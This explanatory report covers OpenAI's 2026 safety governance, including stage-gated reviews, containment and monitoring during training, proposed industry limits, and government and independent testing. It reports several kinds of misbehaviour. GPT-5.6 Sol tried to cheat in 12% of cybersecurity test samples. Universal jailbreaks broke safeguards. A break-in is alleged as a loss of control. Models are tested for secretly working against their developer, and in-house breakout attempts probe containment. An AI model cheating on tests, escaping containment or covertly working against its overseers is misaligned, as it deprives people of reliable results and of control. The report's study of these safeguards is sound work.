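On August 7th, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that its next model, Astra, was Critical in cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on August 18th, said that the two events had made it more urgent to improve monitoring and containment throughout training. On September 1st, OpenAI announced that Astra had become its first model to reach Critical.

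In 2025, OpenAI wrote in its framework that it would halt development of any Critical model until it had specified the safeguards such a model needed. It expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. But according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), the company was still rewriting the framework two weeks before it rated Astra Critical. OpenAI apparently had not published a replacement by the end of November, though it had described many of its new practices in separate posts.

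In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to write structured safety documents before continuing any reinforcement learning on their most advanced models. Ideally these would be full safety cases, but OpenAI considers that a distant goal because new abilities are hard to predict.

By November, OpenAI was comparing capability with safeguards at several points in a model's development. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) divides development into research, use by the company's employees, and release to outsiders. A model has to pass a safety review before it moves to the next stage. In each review, OpenAI asks whether the protections together are adequate for what the model can do and what it has access to.

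OpenAI relies least on a model's good behaviour during the research stage, when it is least sure of that behaviour. It relies mainly on isolation and monitoring then, and now thinks its most advanced models should have no live internet access during training. It also has teams of its strongest models try to break out of the isolated systems, to find weaknesses first. The model's behaviour matters more after release, when isolation would make the model much less useful.

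OpenAI says these reviews have slowed its releases, and that it held back GPT-6.1 Astra because meeting the company's standards required more time. But OpenAI is vague about who checks the reviews. It says its determinations "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group, whereas the 2025 framework makes that group responsible for assessing the safeguards before a High model is released.

### A common limit for all developers

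A company that holds back a model may lose customers to one that doesn't. OpenAI says the pause it began in September hurt it competitively, and on November 30th it proposed industry-wide limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities. *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (News, 2026) reports that developers would have to show that their safeguards were sufficient before building anything more powerful. The first limit would depend on whether developers could reliably monitor a model's behaviour.

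A shared limit would require a competitor with weaker safeguards to improve them, whereas the exception in the 2025 framework allows OpenAI to relax its own.

To compare models from different companies, OpenAI suggests using perplexity along with other tests. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts a fixed piece of text. If p₁ to p_N are the probabilities it gave to the N tokens that actually came next, then

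perplexity = exp( −(1/N) × Σ log pᵢ )

A model that gave every correct token a probability of 1/10 would have a perplexity of 10, and a better model would have a lower perplexity. The model cannot refuse during this measurement because it only assigns probabilities to existing text. But perplexity is a very general measure, so two models with the same perplexity could differ greatly in their ability in biology. Training a model to behave as a chatbot can also change its perplexity without changing what it knows. Developers would therefore still need separate tests of hazardous capabilities.

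### Laws and public testing

In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a second framework explaining how its practices fit California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the code of practice for general-purpose models under the European Union's AI Act. OpenAI says that the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation and that some of its internal practices go beyond what the law requires.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* and Preparedness Framework cover different risks. The *Frontier Governance Framework* sets risk tiers for cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. In 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the Preparedness Framework, saying that it did not fit the definition of severe harm and that many of its risks needed society-wide solutions. It also stopped tracking nuclear and radiological capabilities as closely,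 partly because nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development without classified information.

These differences affect how much refusals matter. For political manipulation, the Preparedness Framework refers to rules on how OpenAI's models should behave and how customers may use them, so it deals with the problem more through behaviour than through a capability threshold. For nuclear weapons, OpenAI trains its models to refuse dangerous requests and tests those refusals, but it can't properly measure the capability on its own. A refusal test may then be a company's best evidence, even though it leaves the model's ability uncertain.

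Government testers have access to expertise that companies lack. The AI Security Institute measured GPT-5.6 Sol's capability separately from its safeguards. On the institute's expert-level hacking challenges, Sol scored 95.0% and GPT-5.5 85.0%, with margins of error of about 10 points or more. Sol also completed the institute's simulated 32-step attack on a company's network in 7 of 10 attempts, compared with 2 of 10 for GPT-5.5.

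According to OpenAI, the institute concluded that Sol could attack at least small company networks with weak defences if it already had access to the network and someone told it to attack. The institute cautioned that real networks are larger and more complicated than its simulation. Sol also tried to cheat in 12% of the samples in the institute's cybersecurity tests, which makes the scores harder to interpret.

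These results and the universal jailbreaks together suggest that an attacker who got past the safeguards could have used Sol against some real organisations. Neither the results nor the jailbreaks would have shown this alone.

The institute's findings led OpenAI to improve its safeguards, but the company made the decision to release. In the United States, the Commerce Department went much further by ordering Claude Fable 5 suspended for foreign nationals over one narrow jailbreak.

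California has also sued OpenAI, and the state's attorney general claims that the Hugging Face break-in was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. Under a White House agreement, OpenAI accepted independent assessments of its safety controls. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire will get access to some of the same material as OpenAI's researchers, including unreleased models and training data.

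These assessments will mostly examine whether the models behave as OpenAI intends. Apollo will look for signs that the models could secretly work against OpenAI and check whether the company's safeguards would detect this. METR will assess the models' behaviour and the monitoring of OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own tests, and Goodfire will analyse models as they train. None of the published plans covers how much a jailbroken model could help someone make a biological weapon. OpenAI describes these assessments as a first phase, so later ones could cover that question.

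### What published reports leave out

In its framework, OpenAI promises to publish the scope of its testing, the results for each kind of capability it tracks, its reasons for releasing a model, and information about the safeguards of any model above High. It allows itself to shorten or remove parts to protect safety or its intellectual property. The GPT-5.6 card covers all four subjects at length but omits some details needed to check the company's conclusions.

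OpenAI doesn't state the refusal rate for every capability test in the card, so readers can't tell whether it met its own requirement that refusals be negligible. For example, it gives no count of refusals for its own cybersecurity tests. Sol scored 96.7% on the hacking challenges, so refusals can't have lowered that score much, but they could have had a larger effect on the tests that OpenAI used to rule out Critical.

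The section on safeguards is a public summary of a longer internal report. OpenAI says the full version contains information that could help attackers, which is a good reason to withhold parts of it. But the summary also leaves out estimates of the risk remaining after the safeguards and of how much risk the company would have accepted. Publishing those figures would give attackers little help, and would let readers see why OpenAI considered the safeguards sufficient when the AI Security Institute had broken them in every round.

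OpenAI has also developed four scenarios in which an expert uses a model to create a new biological threat, and has kept the details private because they could be dangerous. It shared the scenarios with selected outside specialists, who helped turn them into six test tasks. When red-teamers attempted these tasks, the safeguards caught 93.5% of their key prompts. Readers can't judge whether the tasks are realistic, so this figure is useful mainly to OpenAI and the specialists who have seen the tasks.

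The Safety Advisory Group's recommendation is private as well. Under the framework, OpenAI's employees can ask for a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation, with limits for very sensitive information. The public learns only what the company decided, so it can't tell whether leadership followed the group's advice.
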